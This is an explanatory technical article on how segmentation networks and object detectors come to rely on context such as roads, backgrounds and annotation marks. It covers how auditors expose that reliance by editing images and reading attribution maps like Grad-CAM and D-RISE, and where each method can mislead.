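# Finding hidden context bias in segmentation and object detection models

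## Background: masks, boxes, context and attribution maps

Semantic segmentation and object detection are computer vision tasks in which a neural network locates and names objects in an image. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, and an object detector draws a box around each object and gives the box a class. Both learn from annotated photographs, where objects tend to appear in the same surroundings. A model can therefore come to depend more on an object's surroundings than on the object itself, and its accuracy on ordinary test images may not reveal this.

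*Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) describes a photograph of a cow on a road in which a segmentation network labels the cow as a horse. When Hoyer and colleagues removed everything in the image except the cow, the network labelled it correctly. They attribute the error to a bias the network learned from its training data, where horses appear on roads more often than cows do. The cow was the same in both runs, so something in its surroundings must have changed the prediction. A single photograph cannot show how often this happens, or whether the road was responsible rather than some other part of the scene.

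### What the models output

Most of the models discussed here are convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and channels in later layers to larger structures such as wheels or fur.

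In a segmentation network the last layer has one channel per class. U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, designed for biomedical images, ends with a layer that turns 64 numbers at each pixel position into one number per class. This raw score is the logit. The softmax function converts the logits a₁(x), a₂(x), … at pixel x into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(a_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(a_j(x))

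Suppose a pixel gets a logit of 3 for horse, 2 for cow and 0 for road. The probabilities are then about 0.71 for horse and 0.26 for cow, with the rest for road. The model assigns the pixel to the class with the highest logit, so the label would change to cow if the cow logit rose by slightly more than 1 relative to the horse logit. The pixels that a model assigns to a class form its mask for that class. "Mask" can also mean the set of pixels that human annotators marked as the object.

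U-Net and DeepLabV3+ are both designed to use the surroundings of a pixel. U-Net has a contracting path, which lowers the resolution "to capture context", and an expanding path, which restores the resolution so that the network can place boundaries precisely. An earlier method classified each pixel from a small patch around it. Ronneberger and colleagues point out that large patches made localisation less accurate in that method, while small patches gave the network little context. *Encoder-Decoder with Atrous Separable Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepLabV3+, which gathers contextual information at several scales and adds a decoder that sharpens object boundaries.

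A detector outputs a list of boxes. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, the first of a long family of detectors. YOLO predicts all boxes in one pass over the whole image. The original version divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, or 98 in total. Each box has a centre (two coordinates), a width, a height and a confidence value, and each cell has a probability for each of 20 classes. The confidence is meant to equal the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the true one. IoU is the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for regions that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Two equal boxes, one of them shifted sideways by half its width, have an IoU of one third. Researchers also use IoU to compare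 a predicted mask with an annotator's.

Later YOLO versions differ in detail, but for an audit it is enough to treat their output as a table in which each row gives one box's four coordinates and its score for every class. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022 preprint and 2023 workshop paper) describes detectors this way and tests L-CRP, its method for splitting a prediction into learned features, on U-Net, DeepLabV3+, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6.

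Most models in this field learned from three public datasets. Cityscapes consists of urban street scenes with a class label for every pixel. Pascal VOC covers 20 everyday classes, including people, animals and vehicles. MS COCO shows objects from 80 classes in their natural settings, with a box and a mask for each object.

### Context and context bias

Context means everything in the image outside the object that the model segments or detects. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020) divides it into scenes, such as the open water around a boat, and other objects, such as the skier who appears with skis. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) also count lighting as context, although their experiments cover only co-occurring objects. The kind of context matters when comparing results, because a model may be robust when a co-occurring object is missing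 and still fail on an unfamiliar background.

Using context is not in itself a fault, and people do it too, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Redmon and colleagues found that YOLO mistook background for an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, a leading detector of the time, and attributed this to YOLO's access to the whole image. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), 35 image-recognition models relied mainly on the object but lost about 12 to 16 percentage points of accuracy when a neutral background replaced the natural one. Given only the background, the models still tended to guess classes similar to the missing object, with about a quarter of their wrong answers among the 25 classes nearest to it in appearance and meaning. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect the oddity of a cut-out object on a plain background rather than the loss of useful information.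 The three neutral backgrounds gave similar results, which makes it less likely that any one of them caused the drop.

Context bias is a learned reliance on context that makes predictions fail when the usual surroundings change. The textbook illustrates it with keyboards, which nearly always appear with monitors. If monitors are easier to recognise, a model may base its keyboard score mainly on them. Removing the monitors then lowers the score for "keyboard", while removing the keyboard leaves it high. The monitor is a shortcut, a cue that usually accompanies the object and can stand in for it during training. As a result, the model misses a keyboard that sits alone on a desk and reports a keyboard where there is only a monitor.

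People have to judge case by case, with the model's intended use in mind, whether its dependence on context is harmful, because the amount of dependence does not settle this. Shetty and colleagues describe a segmentation model that often relabelled a pot as a trash can after they removed the plant from it. They consider this reasonable because a pot without a plant does look like a trash can. The same model used cars to tell road from sidewalk, which they call undesirable because an empty road is still a road and a self-driving car has to recognise it. The two cases differ in whether the object's own appearance was enough to identify it.

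Training data encourages both useful and harmful reliance on context, because both start from the same statistics. The replication study *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) gives the example of microwaves, which appear mostly in kitchens along with refrigerators and ovens. Shetty and colleagues found that at least 90% of the MS COCO images with a skateboard, a surfboard, a tennis racket or a handbag also contain a person. The relation can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Dreyer and colleagues report that 97% of training images with a surfboard show a person, while only 5% of those with a person show a surfboard. A person is therefore weak evidence for a surfboard, but a model that relies on people to detect surfboards will rarely miss one for that reason.

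Nothing in the usual training procedure discourages a model from using such a cue. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a measure of error. In U-Net, the loss at each pixel depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class, weighted by the pixel's importance. An annotator's mask therefore specifies which pixels should be labelled "cow", but does not restrict which pixels the network can use to predict that label. If the grass around cows helps lower the loss, the network will tend to use it. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images and share their co-occurrences, so the shortcut works on them too.

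It would be natural to expect larger models and larger datasets to have solved this problem. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested that expectation on five families of current models, including detectors, self-supervised networks and multimodal language models. To decide which objects are typical companions, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / (−log p(a, b))

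Here p(a) is the share of images that contain class a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both classes. NPMI is 0 if the two classes occur together as often as chance predicts, rises towards 1 if they always occur together and falls towards −1 if they never do. Dividing by p(a) p(b) corrects for classes such as "person" that appear with almost everything. A toaster scores high with a microwave and low with a car. For each class, Gairola and colleagues then compared MS COCO images in which it appeared with typical companion classes (the top fifth of its NPMI values) with images in which it appeared with atypical ones (the bottom fifth). Every family did worse on the atypical images, by 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points. The families use different accuracy measures, so these drops can't be used to rank them.

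Photographs that show objects in unusual combinations could be harder for other reasons, such as clutter or small objects. Gairola and colleagues therefore also generated synthetic scenes with controlled combinations of objects, and asked people to list what they saw in a sample of them. Human recall of an object was 1.0 point lower when it appeared with objects it never appears with in MS COCO than when it appeared alone. For a network trained with standard methods, recall was 31.0 points lower. This is good evidence that the difficulty comes from the model rather than the pictures, at least for that network. The study covers classification and detection, and it remains an open question whether current segmentation models show gaps this large.

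Backgrounds also affect current detectors. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed objects on new natural backgrounds and found that five detectors, including the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR, missed 90% to 227% more objects than before. They also sorted unedited MS COCO images by how strongly object and scene go together. Average precision, a standard summary of detection accuracy, was highest in the middle of this scale. It was 23% to 35% lower in the least typical fifth of images and 6% to 14% lower in the most typical fifth. Gairola and colleagues compared only the two ends of their own scale, so their design could not have revealed a peak in between. Accuracy may therefore not rise steadily with typicality, although it is clearly lower at the atypical end than at the typical end.

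### Attribution maps

These tests show that a model depends on context. To learn which part of an image influenced a particular prediction, researchers compute an attribution map, which scores each input pixel by its contribution to a chosen output. This output must be a single number, called the target score. For a detector, it can be the class logit of one box. For the cow on the road, it could be the "horse" logit averaged over the animal's pixels. There are two basic ways to compute an attribution map.

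One way follows gradients from the target score back to the input. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network yields it for all pixels at once. The simplest map adds up the absolute gradients over the three colour values c of each pixel (i, j), where s is the target score and x the image:

M(i, j) = Σ_c | ∂s / ∂x(i, j, c) |

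Maps of this sort tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a widely used variant, stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually a late one. It averages the gradient over all positions of each channel, which gives one weight per channel:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_(i,j) ∂s / ∂A_k(i, j)

where A_k is channel k and Z the number of positions in it. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, Σ_k w_k A_k, with negative values set to zero and the result enlarged to the size of the image. It is smoother than a plain gradient map but also coarser, because late layers have a low resolution. Dreyer and colleagues observe that Grad-CAM in effect rescales the activations. A channel that responds to two cows gets one weight for both, so the map can highlight the second cow even when the target score concerns only the first.

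The other way is to cover parts of the image and watch how the output changes. Occlusion, the simplest version, places a grey square over part of the image, runs the model again and records how far the target score falls. Repeating this at many positions produces a map. If the road caused the "horse" label, covering the road should lower the "horse" score. Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals, but it is slow, because a 20 × 20 grid of positions requires 400 runs for one prediction. Dreyer and colleagues put the running time of such methods at minutes per image, compared with seconds for their own gradient-based method. Occlusion can also miss evidence that occurs more than once, since covering one stretch of road leaves the rest visible.

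Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the image, while occlusion measures the effect of removing part of it, so their maps can differ and one may be more faithful than the other. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used, and it has little to do with how sensible the explanation looks. If the road caused the error, a faithful map will highlight the road, although a viewer might find a map that highlights the animal's head more convincing. Hoyer and colleagues warn that gradient-based maps may be unfaithful to the model, and that methods which alter the image can pick out arbitrary regions because of artefacts in the network. The usual check is to remove the parts of the image ranked highest in the explanation and see whether the target score changes more than it does after removing other parts.

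An audit for context bias starts with edited images. If a prediction changes when only the surroundings change, that is direct evidence that the model depends on context. Attribution maps then help locate the source of that dependence, first over the whole image and then over the surroundings alone. If a map is too vague, the auditor splits the prediction into concepts (the separate features the model has learned to encode), checks that the split is faithful, and scores how much each concept draws on the background. A high score suggests a shortcut but does not prove one, so the auditor then switches off the suspect concepts or edits the background again, and corrects the model if the shortcut is real.

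## Testing for context dependence by editing images

Comparing the cow with and without its surroundings tested for context dependence in one photograph. An audit must repeat this comparison on many images, with a rule for deciding when a prediction has changed.

### Removing an object

Shetty and colleagues built such a test for semantic segmentation. They applied it to UPerNet, a convolutional network that they trained on ADE20k, a dataset of varied scenes with labels for 140 classes. The procedure has four steps:

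1. Choose one object in the image, such as a car, and take the mask that annotators drew for it. Widen the mask by a few pixels so that it includes the object's edge.
2. Delete everything inside the mask and fill the hole by inpainting, in which a second network generates plausible background.
3. Run the segmentation model on the original image and on the edited one.
4. For each of the other classes, compute the IoU of the predicted mask and the annotators' mask in both images, and record the difference.

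Repeating this over a dataset gives a table of class pairs. The entry for a pair is the share of images in which removing class c_j noticeably changed the mask of class c_i:

AR(c_i, c_j) = Σ_I 1[ |ΔIoU| ≥ α ] / Σ_I 1[ c_i and c_j both occur in I ]

Both sums run over the images I. The term 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, ΔIoU is the change in the IoU of class c_i after c_j is removed, and α is a threshold the auditor chooses.

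Suppose that 200 test images contain both a car and a sidewalk, and that α is 0.1. In one image, the sidewalk's IoU falls from 0.70 to 0.52 when the car is removed, so the image counts. In another, it falls only to 0.66, so the image doesn't count. If 44 of the 200 images count, AR(sidewalk, car) is 44/200, or 0.22. If α were 0.2, perhaps only 18 images would count, and AR would be 0.09. Shetty and colleagues do not give the α behind their percentages, so the percentages are a better guide to which classes depend on each other than to how strongly they do.

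Step 4 can penalize correct predictions, because the annotators' mask still labels the removed car's pixels as "car" although the edited image now shows road there. If the original road covers 10,000 pixels and the filled area 2,000, a model that correctly labels all 12,000 as road gets an IoU of 0.83 instead of 1. The auditor should therefore leave out the filled pixels and score only the rest of the image, which is also the part that Shetty and colleagues set out to measure.

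For most pairs of classes, removal had little effect on UPerNet, but removing cars changed the IoU of road in 21% of images and of sidewalk in 22%, and removing plants changed the IoU of pots in 50%. Pillows were the most sensitive of the classes highlighted in the paper. Removing the class that affected them most changed their IoU in 53% of images. These percentages include improvements as well as declines, because the formula uses the absolute value of ΔIoU. Removing a lamp tended to improve the mask of a ceiling light, and removing an armchair improved the masks of chairs and sofas, probably because it left fewer similar objects for the model to confuse. An auditor looking for harmful dependence should also check the average signed change.

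Shetty and colleagues also compared unedited photographs with and without cars. On 258 validation images with cars, UPerNet reached an IoU of 0.86 for road and 0.67 for sidewalk. On 149 images without cars, it reached 0.68 and 0.40. These gaps are large, but they are weaker evidence than the edits, which keep the street the same in both images. A street without cars may be a country lane or a path through a park, where the border between road and sidewalk is less distinct, so a model that did not rely on cars could still do worse there.

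Another result suggests that dependence on cars accounts for part of the gap. When Shetty and colleagues retrained the model on images with objects removed, its scores on the 149 images without cars rose to 0.72 and 0.46, while its scores on images with cars stayed level or fell slightly. The photographs were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the improvement, though it may explain much of the gap that remained. But the natural split contains no editing artefacts, so it is worth running alongside the edits.

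The same tools can test for the opposite error, in which a model reports an object that is not there. Shetty and colleagues tested an image classifier trained on MS COCO by comparing edits that removed an object with edits that kept it but removed a companion object. The classifier's score for the object should be lower when the object itself is removed. In 34% of cases, the score without the object was higher than the lowest score with the object present. For computer mice this happened more than 90% of the time, even though the classifier's average precision for mice was 0.88. *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (2025) extends the idea to segmentation models that take text prompts. It replaces an object with a similar one, leaves all other pixels unchanged and prompts the model for the original object, so the correct response is no mask.

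### Pasting objects into a scene

*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) tested object detectors by adding objects to images instead of removing them. Its method, object transplanting, cuts an object out of one MS COCO image along its mask and pastes it into another image at many positions. In one example, an elephant was moved around a photograph of a living room. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one of them. Its output for the rest of the room also changed, as it missed a cup and a book and labelled a chair as a couch.

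To measure how often this happens, Rosenfeld and colleagues paired each box from the original image with a box of the same class from the edited one. They added up the IoUs of the pairs and divided the sum by the larger of the two images' box counts, after subtracting one from the edited image's count for the pasted object. Suppose a detector finds four objects in the original image, then finds the elephant and three of those four in the edited one, with IoUs of 1, 1 and 0.9. The score is 2.9/4, or about 0.73. They counted a position as affected if the score fell below a threshold.

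Across 29 images, with a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object affected 20.6% of positions. Much of this was occlusion, since the pasted object often covered part of another one. When Rosenfeld and colleagues counted only positions where it covered nothing, the share fell to 4.5%. With a threshold of 0.99, which registers even slight shifts of a box, the shares were 75.6% overall and 22.4% without occlusion. The figures without occlusion are the ones relevant to context, though context may not explain all of the remaining effect. Pasting along a mask leaves abrupt edges that photographs do not contain, and a network may react to those. Unusual combinations of objects do not fully explain the errors either, because similar errors appeared when the pasted object was a copy of something already in the image.

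In a smaller experiment in the same paper, YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the detected box did not correct the label. When Rosenfeld and colleagues also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". This is only one image, but detection boxes usually contain some background, so an auditor who edits only what lies outside the box may miss the cause of an error.

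### Medical images

A segmentation model can fail to segment an organ when the cue that usually accompanies it is missing from the image. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model is unlikely to make the opposite error of segmenting an organ that is absent, because it has to trace the organ's outline, and a cue elsewhere in the image does not reveal where the outline runs.

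Their first case is fetal ultrasound. Sonographers mark the images with text and calipers, the small crosses that show where they took a measurement, and the marks differ between parts of the body. Lin and colleagues split 3,775 images into training, validation and test sets, trained a network, and then removed the marks from the test images by inpainting. They measured accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two masks share divided by the sum of their areas. Dice fell from 77.0 to 70.9 (out of 100) for views of the head and from 76.3 to 71.8 for the cervix. It fell less for the abdomen (3.2 points) and the femur (2.0 points).

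Inpainting could have caused some of these losses, but Lin and colleagues also ran a test that did not use it. They collected 110 screen recordings of examinations, in which the sonographer freezes the image and then adds the marks. The first and last frames show identical anatomy, so a model that ignored the marks would produce the same mask for both, with a Dice of 100 between them. Dice averaged 89.1 for the head and 82.4 for the cervix, and rose to 98.4 and 97.0 after training on images without marks. Where such recordings are available, they are preferable to inpainting because they are about as close as an auditor can get to a perfect edit.

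The second case involves the border of the image. Datasets of skin lesions usually show the lesion in the middle of the picture. Many convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, called zero padding, to keep the output the same size as the input. Filters near the edge take in some of these zeros, which makes pixels there recognisable, and in training those pixels almost always belong to the background. Lin and colleagues trained a U-Net on whole images and tested it on randomly chosen quarters of images, where lesions often touch the edge. The quarters still showed real lesions and real skin, and only the position of the border had changed. The U-Net's accuracy fell with distance from the centre. A U-Net trained on quarters did not show this decline.

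### Current models

Most of these results come from older convolutional networks. Many recent detectors use transformers, networks in which each part of an image can draw information directly from distant parts. Zlotnikov and colleagues included three transformer detectors in their background swaps, and all three still depended on context. On 1,079 MS COCO images with one object each, missed objects increased least for Deformable DETR and most for Faster R-CNN, an older convolutional design, among the five detectors tested. D-FINE (152%) and RF-DETR (184%) fell in between. These percentages are relative to each detector's own misses on the original images, so a detector that missed few objects at first can show a large increase. The figures therefore don't establish that transformers are more robust to background changes.

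Zlotnikov and colleagues also examined how the detectors failed. A detector generates many candidate boxes and discards those with low confidence, so it can miss an object because the right box scored too low or because the detector never generated one. For the least compatible fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with at least one well-placed candidate fell by 22.5%, while the average confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered part of the loss. An auditor who compares only the confidence of boxes found in both images would miss most of the effect.

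Pasting artefacts may again be a cause, although the pattern persisted when Zlotnikov and colleagues changed how they blended the objects into their backgrounds. In unedited photographs, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. These increases are smaller than those in the edited images, so pasting may have added to the misses, but the two comparisons use different baselines.

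Open-vocabulary detectors return boxes for whatever a text prompt names and are trained on far larger and more varied data. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested four of them, including Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, by inpainting unusual objects onto roads. Misses depended more on the scene than on the object. When they ranked scenes by the number of misses, the rankings from four different sets of generated objects correlated at 0.90 to 0.96. When they placed objects at random positions on the same road, Grounding DINO's misses clustered in particular areas, even when every object was a robot.

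This shows that detection depends on something other than the kind of object, but it does not isolate the effect of context, because moving an object of fixed size also changes its contrast with the road and how plausible its size looks at that distance. The prompt also had a strong effect. YOLO-World missed 157 of 179 real objects with the prompt "object" and 46 with "object on the street". Anyone who repeats these tests on a model that takes text prompts therefore has to keep the wording fixed.

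Segment Anything (SAM) models return a mask for whatever the user indicates. The first two versions take clicks or boxes, and SAM 3 also takes phrases. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SAM 3 and four other systems that take text prompts. They used an image generator to replace an object's surroundings, then prompted each system with a wrong name that the new surroundings suggest. For example, they put a teddy bear in the snow and used the prompt "polar bear". In a separate set of images, they changed the object's surface instead, for example by giving a suitcase a giraffe's pattern. The table shows how often each system accepted the wrong name.

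| System | New surroundings | New surface pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| SAM 3 | 7.9% | 10.3% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| YOLO-World | 70.5% | 18.7% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 98.1% | 90.5% |

Most of the misleading surroundings did not cause errors in SAM 3. Grounded SAM 2 accepted nearly every wrong name, whatever the edit, so its 98.1% is poor evidence of context dependence. The difference between YOLO-World's columns is more suggestive, but the wrong names in the two sets are not equally wrong. "Snowboarder" for a skateboarder in the snow is closer to the truth than "giraffe" for a suitcase. Trying the same wrong name on the unedited photograph would control for this. If a model also accepts "polar bear" for a teddy bear on a carpet, the added snow does not explain the error.

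No one appears to have published an object-removal test of the SAM versions that take clicks or boxes. These versions may depend less on context because their prompts already give the object's location, but that is a guess.

### How the procedure can fail

Inpainting removes an object, but the fill has its own texture and may leave a seam, and the model might respond to these instead of the object's absence. Shetty and colleagues checked for this by mirroring the object's mask and inpainting that region on the other side of the image, leaving the object in place. In their examples, this hardly changed UPerNet's output, whereas removing the car or the street sign changed it a great deal. The removals also affected few class pairs, which suggests that artefacts were not the cause, since they would probably disturb many pairs. However, the evidence from the mirrored edit is limited to the images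 they show. An auditor can run it on the whole test set and compute AR for both kinds of edit.

The size of this problem varies with the editor and the model. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used another control, a "no-op" edit that asks the editing model to reproduce the image unchanged. It tested a model that answers questions about images on 500 images and measured how far its answer probabilities moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing an object moved them by 0.096 on average, and the reported difference implies about 0.035 for the no-op edit. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the figures were 0.138 and about 0.079. Removal clearly had its own effect, but the no-op edit produced a shift more than a third as large without step-by-step reasoning and more than half as large with it.

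The fill may also reflect what usually appears in such scenes in the inpainting network's training data. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) checked for this by regenerating all 1,306 edited scenes with a second inpainting network of a different type, and its main findings held. Human review is another safeguard, but it can eliminate most of the images. Liang and colleagues kept only 2,146 of 48,423 generated images (4.4%).

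Some editing failures hide a dependence instead of exaggerating it. *ObjectDrop* (2024) found that the editing methods it compared left shadows and reflections behind. A car's shadow on an otherwise empty road is still evidence of a car, and widening the mask by a few pixels will not remove it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) therefore rejects edited frames where such traces remain, for instance the red glare from a removed vehicle's taillight.

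Replacing the context with a blank colour avoids inpainting, but the blank is also context. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested this in image retrieval, where a network converts each image into a list of numbers and the search returns images with similar lists. When a search with a cut-out object failed, the closest matches were images of plain backgrounds, because the query's list also encoded the blank area. Convolutional networks and transformers both showed the effect, and it was far stronger for small objects.

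Large objects are also difficult to remove. Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because with larger ones the inpainting network has to generate most of the scene. They also excluded classes such as road, sky and field. Removal can therefore show whether a model relies on the car to find the road, but not whether it relies on the grass to find the cow. To test that, the auditor has to replace the whole background, which brings back the problems of pasting.

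The most serious limit is that the auditor has to decide in advance what to remove. With annotated masks, the auditor can try every class, as Shetty and colleagues did, but 90 removable classes and 140 affected ones make 12,600 pairs, and those that rarely occur together yield too few images for a reliable ratio. Like occlusion, removing one object at a time can also miss a cue that appears more than once in an image. The annotated classes include only what the annotators thought worth labelling. Lin and colleagues tested calipers because earlier work had found that image classifiers rely on them. They found the border shortcut by reasoning about zero padding. Removing objects would not have exposed it, because the cue lies outside the photograph.

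## Why an attribution map looks like the predicted mask or box

With an attribution map, the auditor does not have to decide in advance what to remove. For segmentation models and detectors, however, Dreyer and colleagues observe that these maps often resemble the model's output, with a bright patch in the shape of the predicted mask or inside the predicted box. Whether such a map proves that the model ignored the surroundings depends on how the target score is defined, how the network passes information to its output and how people read heatmaps.

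### Target scores for masks

The target score for a mask usually combines the logits of many pixels. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, add up the logits of one class over a chosen region:

s = Σ_(u in R) a_c(u)

Seg-Grad-CAM replaces the classifier's score in Grad-CAM with the sum of a_c(u) over R, where a_c(u) is the logit of class c at pixel u and R is a region. R can be a single pixel, one object or the whole image, and the predicted mask is a common choice. The method otherwise works like Grad-CAM, with one weight per channel.

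Dividing the sum by the number of pixels in R gives the average logit and scales every value in the map by the same factor, so the map looks the same. Using probabilities instead of logits changes the map's appearance. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p equals the gradient of the difference between the two logits, multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.24 at p = 0.6 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. Pixels with p near 0 or 1 therefore contribute almost nothing to a gradient map, while uncertain pixels, which often lie along the object's edge, dominate it.

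An attribution map for one class's logit also omits effects on the other classes' logits. If the road made the model label a cow as a horse by raising the "horse" logit, a map for the "cow" logit might not show the road. An auditor who wants to know why the model predicted one label instead of another should map the difference between the two logits.

Seg-Grad-CAM can highlight context that could not have influenced the prediction. Vinogradova and colleagues trained a U-Net on Cityscapes and explained its output at one pixel. They point out that such a map can extend beyond the pixel's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it. This happens because the chosen pixel affects only the channel weights, as with Grad-CAM and the two cows. In another example, a map for the class "sky" was brightest on a tree. Vinogradova and colleagues suggest that the tree may help the network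 find the sky. That is possible, but the brightness shows only that channels with positive weights were active there.

Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, correct this by keeping the position of each gradient:

L = ReLU( Σ_k Up[ Pool(∂s/∂A_k) ] ⊙ A_k )

A_k is channel k. Pool takes the average or maximum of the gradient within each window, Up enlarges the result to the channel's size, ⊙ multiplies position by position, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A window of one position leaves every gradient unchanged, and averaging over a window as large as the channel gives Seg-Grad-CAM. With small windows, a spot that has no influence on R stays dark. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) makes a similar change for medical images, because Seg-Grad-CAM can highlight regions that the network did not use.

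Hasany and colleagues compared the two methods on DeepLabV3, U-Net and UNETR, a medical network with a transformer encoder. The Seg-XRes-CAM maps were more closely confined to the chosen region. Judged by eye, they were also more similar to the maps from RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect.

The correction is sound, but it also makes the maps look more like the mask. Hasany and colleagues tested on a few images whether the highlighted pixels were enough for the model to reproduce its original mask. They hid all but the pixels that scored above 0.2 and ran the model again. Maps made with maximum pooling kept more of the image and let the model match its original mask more closely, while one made with average pooling failed completely. The researchers conclude that Seg-XRes-CAM maps tend to be too narrow. A map confined to the object may therefore omit something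 the model needs, although a mostly hidden image is also unusual input, which could itself affect the result.

### Target scores for boxes

For a detector, gradient methods usually explain the class score of one box:

s = f_(k,c)(x)

where f_(k,c)(x) is the score of class c for box k in image x. Dreyer and colleagues use this target. It leaves out the box's coordinates, so the map concerns the label and not the position. It also needs a box to start from, which rules out objects that the detector missed.

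Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, take a different approach, which they call D-RISE. It covers random parts of the image and measures how well the detection survives. D-RISE needs only the detector's output, and the review *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) still counts it among the notable methods for detectors. It has four steps:

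1. Divide the image into a coarse grid, usually 16 × 16 cells, and leave each cell visible with a probability of 0.5. Enlarge this pattern to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Make 5,000 such patterns.
2. Run the detector on the image under each pattern and collect all the boxes it proposes.
3. Compare every proposal with the original detection and keep the highest similarity as the pattern's weight.
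4. Multiply each pattern by its weight and add them all up.

The similarity between the original detection d and a proposal d′ has three factors:

sim(d, d′) = IoU(L, L′) · [ P·P′ / (‖P‖ ‖P′‖) ] · O′

L and L′ are the two boxes, and P and P′ are their lists of class probabilities. The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 if they are proportional. O′ is the detector's confidence that the new box contains any object, and the formula omits it for detectors that do not output one. The finished map is

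H = Σ_i w_i V_i, with w_i = max_j sim(d, d′_j)

where V_i is pattern i, with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for covered ones.

Suppose a pattern covers the tap above a sink, and the best remaining proposal has an IoU of 0.9, a cosine similarity of 0.8 and an O′ of 0.7. The pattern's weight is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Another pattern leaves the tap visible and has a weight of 0.95 × 1 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Each pattern also covers many other things, so comparing two patterns shows little about the tap, but over thousands of patterns the tap's pixels accumulate more weight than the tiles beside it. Petsiuk and colleagues report that the process takes about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card.

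D-RISE can also explain a detection the model never made, because the auditor can supply any box and label as d. In one image, the detector missed a backpack, but the map for the missing box still highlighted the backpack's straps. In another, the detector labelled a television as a microwave. Petsiuk and colleagues subtracted one label's map from the other's and attributed the error to the surroundings.

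Some of Petsiuk and colleagues' maps extend clearly beyond the box. The detectors used ski poles to find skis and taps to find sinks. For sinks, the researchers cropped the maps of all detections, scaled them to the same size and averaged them. To their surprise, the average was bright above the sink. They then realised that the annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink.

Such cases are exceptions, at least for the map's brightest point. For YOLOv3 on MS COCO, the highest value in the D-RISE map fell inside the object's box in 97% of detections and on the object itself in 85%. These figures measure the map's resemblance to the box or mask only at its peak.

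### Causes of the resemblance

In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends most on the input near it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains this by the number of paths from each input pixel to the output pixel. Take a one-dimensional network with four layers, where every filter is three pixels wide and every weight is 1. An output pixel depends on nine input pixels. The central one reaches it by 19 paths, and those on each side by 16, 10, 4 and 1, moving outward. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the centre has 361 paths and a corner has 1. As layers are added, the distribution of paths across the input approaches a bell curve. The width of this curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the receptive field's width grows linearly.

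Luo and colleagues also measured the effect in a network trained to segment street scenes, which had a receptive field of 505 × 505 pixels. The effective receptive field, the area with a noticeable influence on an output pixel, was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after it, or roughly 7% of the full field's area. These measurements come from convolutional networks of the mid-2010s. The path-counting argument does not apply to transformer layers, because they connect distant parts of an image directly.

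Even an effective field of this size includes a lot of context. If an object is 40 pixels across, more than 90% of a disc 150 pixels wide centred on it lies outside the object. The bell curve explains why a map peaks on the object, but it does not show that the surroundings have little total influence.

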